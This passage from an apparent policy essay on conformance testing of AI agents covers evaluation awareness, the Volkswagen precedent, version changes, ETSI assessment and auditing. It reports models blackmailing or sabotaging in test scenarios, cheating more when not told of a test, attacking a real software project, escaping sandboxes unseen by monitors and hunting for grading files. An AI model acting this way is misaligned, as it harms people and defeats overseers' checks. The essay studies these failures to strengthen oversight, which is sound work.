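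These experiments measured ability, while a safety standard is more concerned with conduct. The closest evidence on conduct comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used three scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation, which reduced the rate to 15%. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

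However, training on lookalike scenarios did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, lowered the rate on the three scenarios just as much and also improved the audit results. A laboratory that ran only the three scenarios would have given both models the same verdict.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a single trick for getting round a model's safeguards. By the same reasoning, a committee can be fairly relaxed about suppliers who train directly for a narrow clause, provided the test covers most of what the clause bans. It should worry more when the test uses a few scenarios to assess a broad quality such as honesty. In either case, the committee could use the IXIT to ask whether the supplier trained the model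 on the test items or on scenarios made to resemble them.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that training a model on tempting scenarios might also make it better at recognising tests, especially if the developer generates the training and test scenarios in the same way.

### What happens when a model recognises a test

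Test recognition, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, is now common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to near American levels within a few months.

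The 96% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour, because a model can raise the possibility of a test and then carry on as it would have anyway. A model might also raise that possibility during ordinary work, so a laboratory would need to compare the figure with the rate in real use.

Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure. Investigators examined the model's internal states, and a judge gave a high score only if the evidence linked the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

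One way to find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is being tested. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried this with Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat, by adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used a single environment and a line that had looked promising in earlier tests.

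Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result at OpenAI. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and naming a wrong objective had the opposite effect to naming the right one. The two results may be compatible, because the line in the Fable experiment also revealed part of the objective.

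Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six of their models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong objective. A test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, which is the reverse of the usual worry. However, the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the two sets of decisions, since harder test cases would produce the same gap.

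Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also described an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic's researchers weakened features inside the model that are associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is good evidence that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour. However, a feature for suspicious content may also help a model avoid real scams, so weakening it could have made the model less careful in general.

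These experiments show that recognition can change a verdict in either direction, and that the size of the effect varies greatly between models. They don't provide a correction that a laboratory could apply to a new product. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open models, found that a model's ability to detect a test doesn't always match its tendency to act on that recognition, so measuring the recognition rate can't replace measuring the effect on behaviour.

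### Verdicts when the model suspects a test

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside organisation declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. ETSI's term for this outcome is an inconclusive verdict.

A violation needs different treatment from a clean run. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the UK institute's July tests, assuming that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in replications that the model often reached this conclusion by invalid reasoning. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even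 if the model believed it was in a simulation.

For an absolute ban, the committee should follow this advice and record a fail, because the clause makes no exception for an agent that thinks the other party is imaginary. A clause that sets a maximum rate is harder to apply, because if a model behaves worse in tests than in use, as OpenAI's did, the supplier could reasonably complain that the measured rate is too high. The supplier should then be able to submit evidence from real use.

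To decide whether clean runs support a pass, a laboratory could run each scenario twice, once as written and once with an added line that names the test and its objective. A drop in failures from 34% to 7% would be easy to detect with about 35 runs of each kind. Such a drop would mean that the model behaves better when it is told about the test. Some of the ordinary runs might then have been clean because the model recognised the test, so the verdict should be inconclusive. Matching rates wouldn't justify a pass, though, because a model that recognises nearly every test without the added line would also produce them.

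### The Volkswagen precedent

Regulators have already dealt with a product that recognised its test. Laboratories measured car emissions by running a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel software detected this procedure from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. It switched the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two Volkswagen diesels and measured nitrogen oxides at roughly 5 to 35 times the American limit, although both models had passed in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the case public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

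American and European law already banned such devices, so regulators mostly changed the tests. The US agency told carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions and declined to say what they would be. The EU, which had begun work on road testing before the scandal, required it for new models from September 2017. Portable instruments measure emissions while the car drives on public roads. The rules set ranges for trip length, temperature and the mix of town, country and motorway driving, but traffic and speeds differ every time. European carmakers also have to tell the authorities about software that changes the emission controls in particular conditions.

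An AI standard could also combine known limits with an unpredictable test run. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people who ordered it, and courts could punish those people. A model, however, can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and no line of code contains the decision. A ban on deliberate cheating would therefore miss most of the problem, so a clause should limit the difference in behaviour between testing and use, whatever its cause. Deliberately training a model on scenarios that resemble the test is closer to what Volkswagen did, at least if the supplier knows that the model behaves worse elsewhere and conceals this.

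Road tests also work partly because a car on a public road is in normal use. An agent in a simulated company is not, and it may be able to tell, for example because every invoice in the customer database has the same date.

### When the tester loses control

ETSI's method relies on the tester's full control of the product. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation the previous month had acted outside their test environment. A laboratory that tests capable agents therefore has to establish control for each product and check it during the test, instead of assuming that its equipment always provides control.

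Control depends on seeing what the agent does, and this has become harder. In one experiment, the UK institute asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's post, that some properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than they had expected.

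*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI's paper on its own incident, concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The barriers around a conformance laboratory's test therefore can't depend on the safeguards the laboratory is testing. A second person should also check the network settings before each test. All four incidents that Anthropic traced to a set-up error occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, so one laboratory's mistake can affect many tests.

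The laboratory should also keep the grading program and the logs on machines that the agent can't reach. Hobbhahn describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. If an agent can read the grading program, it can learn what the test rewards, and if it can edit the logs, the laboratory has no reliable record. Isolating the agent costs money and can make the test easier to recognise, since few real offices cut their computers off from the internet. Realistic copies of outside services can reduce this problem, but the laboratory should accept some loss of realism rather than put people outside the test at risk.

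### Four remedies and their costs

A committee can choose among several ways to protect a test, and combine them.

| Remedy | Effect on training to the test | Effect on recognition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test purposes, secret test cases | Suppliers can't copy the items but can practise on similar ones | Little | Suppliers can't check the cases in advance |
| Regularly replaced items | Limits the value of a leaked item | Little | Writing and validating new items; harder comparisons over time |
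| Sealed tests held by laboratories | Suppliers have nothing to practise on before the first test | Hides the objective, though the model may guess it | Outsiders can't find faults, and laboratories may differ |
| Evidence from real use | No fixed items to practise on | Fewer artificial cues | Privacy, and dependence on the supplier's data |

For the first remedy, a committee could conveniently divide public from secret material where ETSI separates test purposes from test cases. It could publish CRED-01 and keep secret the companies, files and hiding places that a laboratory uses. The secret cases should not all be made from the same template as the published examples, because in the MuSR result practice on one half raised scores on the other. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related control benchmark alongside the main one. For the credential clause, the control might replace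 invoices with hospital appointments and the notes file with an old email.

Another drawback of public test purposes is that they will probably end up in training data, and the OpenAI experiment suggests that a model behaves differently when it has information about the objective. A committee can't avoid this without hiding the requirement, which would make the standard useless to the people who have to follow it.

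Replacing items is an established practice for AI benchmarks. *FictionalQA* (2025) mentions "living" benchmarks with constantly updated tests, as well as private ones that developers can use only by submitting a model to an evaluation server. When items are replaced, however, a supplier who passes in March has taken a different test from one who passes in September. A laboratory can run an older model on both versions to compare their difficulty, although that model may by then have trained on the March items.

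Sealed tests protect the items best if the laboratory can run the model itself. If it sends prompts to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier can record them all. To prevent this, the laboratory needs either a copy of the weights, which developers guard closely, or an agreement that the supplier won't keep the prompts, though compliance is hard to verify. Sealing also prevents the kind of outside audit that found the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

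Prompts from real users lack many of the artificial cues that can help a model recognise a test. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that removes identifying details from users' conversations with an earlier model and has the new model continue them. A laboratory without such data could use public conversations. OpenAI has studied this by having five of its models write new replies in about 100,000 of them. It warns that people now use AI differently, so older conversations may miss current failures.

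Past conversations also contain few examples of rare harms. Few users will have left a forbidden key in a notes file, for instance. An agent's actions also depend on files and websites that may have changed since the conversation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with simulated deployment, adversarial audits and monitoring. A standard would need a similar mixture, with designed tests for rare situations and real use to check whether ordinary behaviour matches the test results.

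### The supplier's right to contest a result

A failed test can keep a product off the market, so the supplier needs to see the evidence behind the result. The test itself may be at fault, for example if a grader model flagged a harmless output, and the supplier can't show this without the evidence. But a supplier who sees every test case can train the next version on them.

A reasonable compromise would give the supplier the clause, the test purposes, the verdict rule, the sampling method and a few worked examples before the test. After a fail, the supplier would see the complete record of each failed run, including the test case, and could ask a second laboratory to grade the same record. It would not see the cases it passed, but if it argued that the whole set was unfair, an independent reviewer bound to secrecy could inspect those too.

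Once the supplier has seen a case, the laboratory should remove it from the secret pool. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 scenarios and uses 600 in each test. If it runs the model itself and a product fails 12 of them, a dispute reveals only those 12. If the model runs on the supplier's servers and the supplier keeps the prompts, all 600 are revealed and the pool lasts for five tests. The laboratory can share failed cases freely if it can keep the rest secret, which is another reason to ask for the weights.

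Some clauses can be tested without keeping the test secret. For example, a standard can publish its test for a file's hash, because a supplier can prepare for it only by publishing the correct hash, which is what the clause requires. A committee that wants to keep a test case secret should have to explain how a supplier who had seen it could learn to pass without meeting the clause.

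## Keeping a verdict valid as the model and the standard change

A verdict applies only to the product version the laboratory tested. Suppose the invoice agent passes CRED-01 and CRED-02 in March, and its supplier replaces the model in April. The certificate still describes the March product accurately, but customers are now using a different one. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, they may not know about the change.

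### What can change after a test

The table lists changes that could affect the credential verdict. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which customers often do to adapt the model to their work.

| Change after the test | Possible effect | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Any behaviour may differ | Repeat all behavioural tests |
| New system prompt | The agent may give the credential list less importance | Repeat all behavioural tests |
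| New tool, such as a web browser | New ways to present a credential | Update the ICS and test tasks that use the tool |
| Weaker safeguard | Requests that the safeguard used to block now get out | Repeat CRED-01 |
| Stricter safeguard | The agent can't finish permitted work | Repeat CRED-02 |
| Larger computing budget, such as 1,000 steps instead of 100 | More chances to find and try key B | Repeat both tests at the new limit |
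| Fine-tuning by a customer | The customer has a different model | Treat it as a new product |

In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects and rerun only the tests for those functions. Nobody can do this reliably with new weights, because training a model to write better French might also change how it handles passwords. New weights should therefore void every verdict on behaviour, while verdicts on documents and most configuration settings can stand.

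Retesting takes only about four days on one machine, assuming ten minutes for each of the 598 clean runs needed for a 0.5% limit. Secret test cases may run out sooner than machine time. A pool large enough for five tests would last five weeks if the supplier released a new version every week and kept the prompts from each test.

The laboratory should test each version against the failure-rate limit itself, rather than only comparing it with the previous version, because small changes add up. If an agent starts with a failure rate of 0.1% and each monthly update adds 0.05 percentage points, no single comparison is likely to reveal a difference, but the ninth update takes the agent past a 0.5% limit.

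A verdict can also become unreliable when nobody has changed the product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarm. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm now receives scores unlike those it was validated on, and it may work less well. An agent depends on outside websites and services in much the same way.

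### How existing rules define a change that matters

EN 304 223 requires security testing for every model that a developer releases, so whether an update must be tested depends on whether it counts as a new model. Provision 5.4.1-2 only recommends treating major updates as new models, and the standard doesn't define "major". The standard does require developers and operators to analyse the security risks when a setting changes, and operators to tell users before updating a model, but neither duty requires repeating any tests.

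The EU AI Act has a more developed rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to Schnurr, the Commission's general guide to product rules allows a provider to skip tests of anything the modification doesn't affect. Skipping tests on that basis is risky for a model with new weights, though it is sensible for a machine with a new guard rail.

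The exception for planned changes gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly, because changes covered by the first assessment don't need a new one. A conformance standard could limit this by requiring the laboratory to test the whole planned range. For example, if a provider wants permission to raise its agent's step limit to 1,000, the laboratory should test the agent at 1,000 steps.

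A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. General-purpose models are harder to fit into this scheme because, as Schnurr points out, they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. A conformance test could provide that baseline, at least for the clauses it covers.

The rules for most high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that systems lawfully on the market by the relevant date can stay there without extra obligations unless their design changes significantly, in which case the full requirements apply. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it could also discourage a supplier from redesigning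 an old system to make it safer.

The EU Code of Practice has a broader trigger, which covers new knowledge about an unchanged model, unlike the AI Act's definition. A provider has to update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power during use, serious incidents and better methods of evaluation. However, the provider makes the first judgement about what is material. For its most capable models, a provider also generally has to update the report at least every six months.

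Company frameworks and risk reports vary more. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Its later risk reports differ in which models they cover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a verdict on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that Anthropic also applied to future models within a stated scope. METR (2026) reviews a report on one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The August 2026 risk report, which METR also reviewed, covers the models that existed on 15 July.

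An assessor can easily check a named model or a date. A verdict that extends to future models saves work, but it is partly a prediction about models nobody has tested. A conformance certificate would be safer if it gave the model's name and version and listed the changes that end its validity.

### ETSI's continuous assessment

ETSI addresses frequent change in TS 104 008, the specification for continuous assessment that includes the leaking assistant example. ETSI argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that developers keep updating and retraining. Under its method, software automatically repeats the measurements and updates the system's status.

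Most of the work comes before the first measurement. The table follows the steps through ETSI's second example, ACME's demand forecasts for a retailer.

| Step | What the provider does | Forecasting example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Collects the laws, standards and policies that apply | AI Act articles on risk management and accuracy |
| Quality dimensions | Chooses the broad qualities to assess | Robustness and accuracy |
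| Risks | Identifies what could go wrong under each quality | Shopping habits change, and the retailer orders too much or too little |
| Measurable requirement | Writes a rule and specifies how often to check it | Detect and address significant drift; check daily and at each deployment |
| Metric | Chooses a number, a unit and a limit | Population stability index, at most 0.20 |
| Measurement | Specifies the tools, inputs and storage of results | Compare training data with current data; keep results for 365 days |
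| Status update | Compares the result with the limit and reports it | 0.27, so the system is "non-conformant (temporary)" |

The provider records these choices in a file that people can review and software can run. Stakeholders approve the file at the start and again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. ETSI doesn't define "significant" here, just as it doesn't define "major" in EN 304 223. The measurements, however, have to run every time the provider deploys a new model. Assessments can also start on a schedule or after a warning sign such as drift or a security anomaly.

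Evidence from development includes code, training settings, data samples, model weights and test results. During operation, the provider adds logs, inputs and outputs, incident reports, and records of changes and settings. An assessor can use these records to check which version was running when something went wrong.

There are three ways to use the results. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records the status. In third-party assessment, an outside body reaches its own conclusion from the report and evidence. In certification, an accredited body audits the evidence and can issue or revoke a certificate. ETSI suggests that a certification body could receive the data continuously and maintain a "living certificate", which software could renew or revoke automatically.

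A company that builds on someone else's model can also have its software query the supplier's status. If the supplier agrees to share its results, the company could learn at once when a new version fails a test. This would help most with models that run on the supplier's servers.

### The forecasting failure

To calculate the population stability index, ACME's measure of drift, the software divides the data into bands and adds up one term for each band:

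index = sum of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here q is the band's share of the training data and p is its share of current data. Suppose 50% of orders in the training data were under €20, and now 75% are. The terms for the bands below and above €20 are 0.25 × ln(1.5) and −0.25 × ln(0.5), which add up to about 0.27. A shift from 50% to about 72% would reach ACME's limit of 0.20.

In the sample report for the first week of August 2025, the index is 0.27 and has been above the limit for three days in a row. ACME plans to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it scales the inputs, with a deadline of 15 August. The daily check caught a change that an annual audit could have missed for months.

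ACME needs a second measure to find out whether the correction worked. Once it retrains on recent data, the software will presumably compare new orders with those data, so the index will fall even if the new model forecasts badly. ACME should therefore compare the new model's forecasts with actual sales. The retrained model is also a new version, so it needs its own verdict on every other requirement that depends on its behaviour.

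ETSI's example doesn't specify whether the retailer should keep using the forecasts during the eight days before the deadline. A retailer can probably tolerate that, but eight days would be far too long if an agent had started to use forbidden credentials. A safety standard should therefore specify which failures require the supplier to suspend the product immediately.

### Who chooses the measurements

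In all three modes, the provider defines the metrics, runs the measuring software and supplies the evidence. An outside assessor may have to verify or accept these choices, but it starts from what the provider has chosen. ETSI allows a provider to accept a risk instead of reducing it, and an accepted risk "is not part of the assessment". A system could therefore be "conformant" even though its provider had excluded the most serious risk from the assessment.

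In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic supported part of its argument with a survey about how people used the model. In its review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Software that only compared the survey result with a limit would not have detected either problem.

The best remedy is for the standard to set the metrics and for the provider only to apply them. ETSI expects precise test methods and limits to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a law. But when the Commission consulted companies about the AI Act, the lack of such standards was one of the problems that emerged. Until they exist, an outside assessor should at least approve the list of accepted risks and take some measurements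 itself.

Monitoring, like past conversations, captures few rare situations. If an agent comes across a forbidden key in one task out of 10,000, a customer who runs 1,000 tasks a week will wait about ten weeks, on average, to see how it behaves once. A laboratory can create 600 such situations in a few days. ETSI's method allows for this because a measurement can be a full test suite as well as a scan of the logs. A committee could require the suite for every new version and use monitoring between versions. For severe harms, each new version should also pass the suite before customers receive it.

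### How quickly the standard ages

ETSI published its AI security requirements as a technical specification in April 2025. The national vote to turn them into a European Standard ran from 8 September to 8 December, and ETSI published the standard that month. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

Eight months from specification to European Standard is fast for a standards body, but models change faster. Anthropic's risk reports had moved from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 by February 2026, and Mythos 5.2 was out by November. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, reports that the length of task a model can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about every 3.5 months for recent models. At that rate, it would grow roughly fivefold in the eight months before publication and almost thirtyfold in the 17 months before the national deadline. The measure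 covers only coding tasks, so other abilities may have grown more slowly.

Progress has probably sped up since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

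Even the lower figures would shorten the useful life of a test. If progress doubles in speed, a set of tasks that would have become too easy in a year may last only six months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Some parts of a standard age more slowly. A rule that an agent shall present only listed credentials would have made sense in 2025 and will probably still make sense in 2030, but the list of attacks the agent has to resist may be out of date within weeks.

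### Separating stable text from changing text

A committee can therefore put the lasting requirements in one document and the parts that need frequent revision in another. ETSI already publishes its tests separately from its standards. For the credential clause, the division might look like this:

| Text | Document | Likely revision |
|---|---|---|
| The clause and the definition of "present" | European Standard, with a national vote | Every few years |
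| Test purposes, verdict rule and limits | Technical specification, with committee approval | Once or twice a year |
| Attack lists and test cases | Dated releases, some of them secret | Every few months |

Frequent revision is normal in telecommunications. *Can AI Speak Standards?* (Käärik, 2026), a presentation by the vice chair of ETSI's testing committee, reports that 97% of the documents 3GPP delivered in 2024 were revisions of existing ones. The figure doesn't measure the size of the changes, since a corrected sentence and a rewritten chapter each count as one revision. Because 3GPP freezes each release, phone makers can build to a fixed version while engineers work on the next release. An AI test specification could also have frozen releases, with each certificate naming the release that the laboratory used.

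The way the main standard refers to the test document then has legal consequences. Under ETSI's rules, if the reference names a version, only that version applies; otherwise, the latest one does. Suppose an agent passes at a limit of 1%, and the committee later lowers the limit to 0.5%. With a versioned reference, the supplier can keep using the old limit until the committee revises the main standard, which could take years. With an unversioned reference, an unchanged product could lose its conformity as soon as the new limit is published.

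A transition period would be a reasonable compromise. New products would have to meet the new limit immediately, and suppliers of certified products might have twelve months to comply.

Moving the limits into the document that can be revised faster also gives more power to the people who revise it. National bodies vote on a European Standard, but a committee can approve a technical specification by itself. The companies that have to pass the test may be well represented on that committee, and they could weaken the requirement considerably by raising the limit, without changing the clause. To prevent this, the main standard could set a maximum of, say, 1%, and allow the committee only to lower it.

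Slow consensus also has drawbacks. The law firm Cooley reports that key technical standards for the AI Act weren't ready, which left companies unsure how to demonstrate conformity. The EU responded by postponing many of the high-risk rules by 16 months. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards were available, but the Parliament and Council chose fixed dates. These give companies more certainty but could arrive before the standards do.

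AI tools could speed up test revision, but Käärik warns that if the same model is used to interpret the requirement, build the product and write the test, one misreading can carry through all three steps unnoticed. A person should therefore check the interpretation, even when the committee is in a hurry.

Some revisions can't wait for a twelve-month transition. If researchers publish an attack that makes most certified agents reveal their keys, the committee should be able to add it to the test list within days and give suppliers perhaps 30 days to retest. The committee could keep this emergency process from becoming the normal way to change the standard by restricting it to attacks that a second laboratory has reproduced, and by letting each addition expire after six months unless the full committee confirms it.

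## Who writes, pays for and runs the tests

ETSI helps write the tests for mobile phones, but laboratories run them and an industry forum certifies the phones. A scheme for frontier AI would need people to do all these jobs, and nobody does most of them yet.

### Roles and candidates

| Role | Possible holders | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting committee: writes the clauses and definitions | ETSI's AI security committee, CEN and CENELEC | Companies that have to pass the test may hold many of the seats |
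| Paid test writers: produce test purposes and code | An ETSI task force | Few people know both test methods and frontier models |
| Laboratories: run the tests | National AI institutes, private evaluators | Developers control access to the models |
| Certifiers: review results, issue and withdraw certificates | Private certification bodies, or a forum like the one for phones | Their income comes from the companies they certify |
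| Regulator: sets limits, supervises laboratories, imposes penalties | The European Commission, a US agency | Political pressure, and competition with developers for staff |

ETSI's committee on securing AI wrote EN 304 223 and knows how attackers work. Its committee on testing methods knows how to turn a requirement into a test that gives a verdict, and according to ETSI, that committee's AI working group also covers documentation, certification and continuous auditing. The two committees would have to work together on a test suite, with paid experts to program it, since volunteers rarely have the time or the skills. CEN and CENELEC, the other two standards bodies that the EU recognises, are writing the standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

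National AI institutes have run tests together and have sometimes tested models before release. Public funding protects them from pressure by clients, but a government that wants its own AI companies to succeed has a stake in the results. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also have the skills to test models, but they work on terms that the developer largely sets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators' contracts with developers are rarely public and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. For example, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, but didn't.

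Developers have the weights, the logs, the engineers and most of the money, but they also have the most to lose from a failed test. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal AI bill to American lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill and might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim favours strict regulation, and Anthropic would no doubt describe its draft differently. But even a developer that sincerely wants regulation will find it hard to be neutral about rules it has to follow.

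A committee needs the developers, because nobody else could tell it whether a test is feasible or why a model failed. It can restrict them to supplying access, evidence and comments, and have others set the limits, choose the test cases and decide the verdicts.

A recent American agreement leaves more to the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. The auditors are due a month before the standards, which each company will write for itself. An auditor could still find serious problems, but customers would have no common requirement to use in comparing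 two companies' results.

### Proposals for outside assessment

Brundage and colleagues want something much more demanding. By frontier AI auditing they mean that outsiders with deep, secure access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support:

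- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

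For the credential test, the assurance level would mainly affect how far the laboratory trusts the IXIT. At a low level, the laboratory might accept the supplier's word that customers get the same system prompt and filters as the tested product. At a higher level, it might compare the IXIT with deployment records and interview the engineers who maintain them. If the certificate gave the assurance level next to the verdict, a customer would know which of these the laboratory had done.

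The proposal also gives a reason not to rely on conformance tests alone. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and the way a company is run, and that a model can do harm without reaching a customer. An auditor who examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole company makes what they call an abstraction error. A pass on the credential clause would be a useful but small part of the evidence in an audit of the whole company.

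To keep auditors independent, they recommend public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the accounting firms that audit listed American companies. Many of the authors work for organisations that could sell such audits or already do similar work, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they know the obstacles first-hand but also have an interest in more audits being done.

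The industry's position is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outsiders: confirming the developer's own work, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. In its example, a model narrowly misses a dangerous capability threshold. An outside assessor might rerun just those tests and find that the original had a programming error or that small changes in wording alter the result. The Forum sees outside assessments as complementing internal safety work, not replacing it, and says developers should use them where appropriate. It hopes that evaluation science, good practice and tools will advance alongside longer-term standards.

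There is a good case for this. If a committee had written SWE-bench Verified into a standard in 2024, developers would have had to pass many faulty tests, and a measurement that works this year may be too easy next year. Few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so a sudden legal duty could produce many poor ones. Exact replication may also require an outsider to see developers' legitimate secrets.

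However, the Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. That is a reason to start on standards now, and "in parallel" doesn't mean waiting. ETSI's advice to alternate between drafting and test writing is one way to do both at once. The larger disagreement is over who decides when an outside assessment is appropriate. If the developer decides, it can skip the assessments it expects to go badly.

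Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would take that decision away from developers. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the US Senate that audits must be mandatory and independent. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August, describes how such audits could work for the few developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

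The blueprint separates checking whether a developer follows its own published safety framework (compliance assurance) from checking whether that framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy assurance). Private verifiers may eventually help with compliance, but the government never delegates the judgement of adequacy. The distinction is similar to that between measuring an assistant's leak rate and deciding that 0.5% is low enough.

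Private verifiers would take on work in three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination, because no healthy market of verifiers exists yet.
2. For each type of risk, the government and one accredited verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

The government would keep a share of the examinations in every phase so that it could still do the work itself and check the verifiers. ARI expects the government to need private help eventually because of the volume of work, not because it lacks competence. This assumes that Congress gives the government the money and hiring powers to compete for specialists, which the blueprint lists as a requirement.

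Developers would pay the fees into a fund that the regulator runs and uses to pay the verifiers. The government would also rotate verifiers and cap the share of income that each may earn from one developer. With so few developers, the cap can't be very strict. A verifier that earned equal audit fees from all six companies in the White House agreement would get about 17% of its audit income from each, so it would need a lot of other work to meet a 10% cap. ARI therefore wants to adjust the cap to the size of the market.

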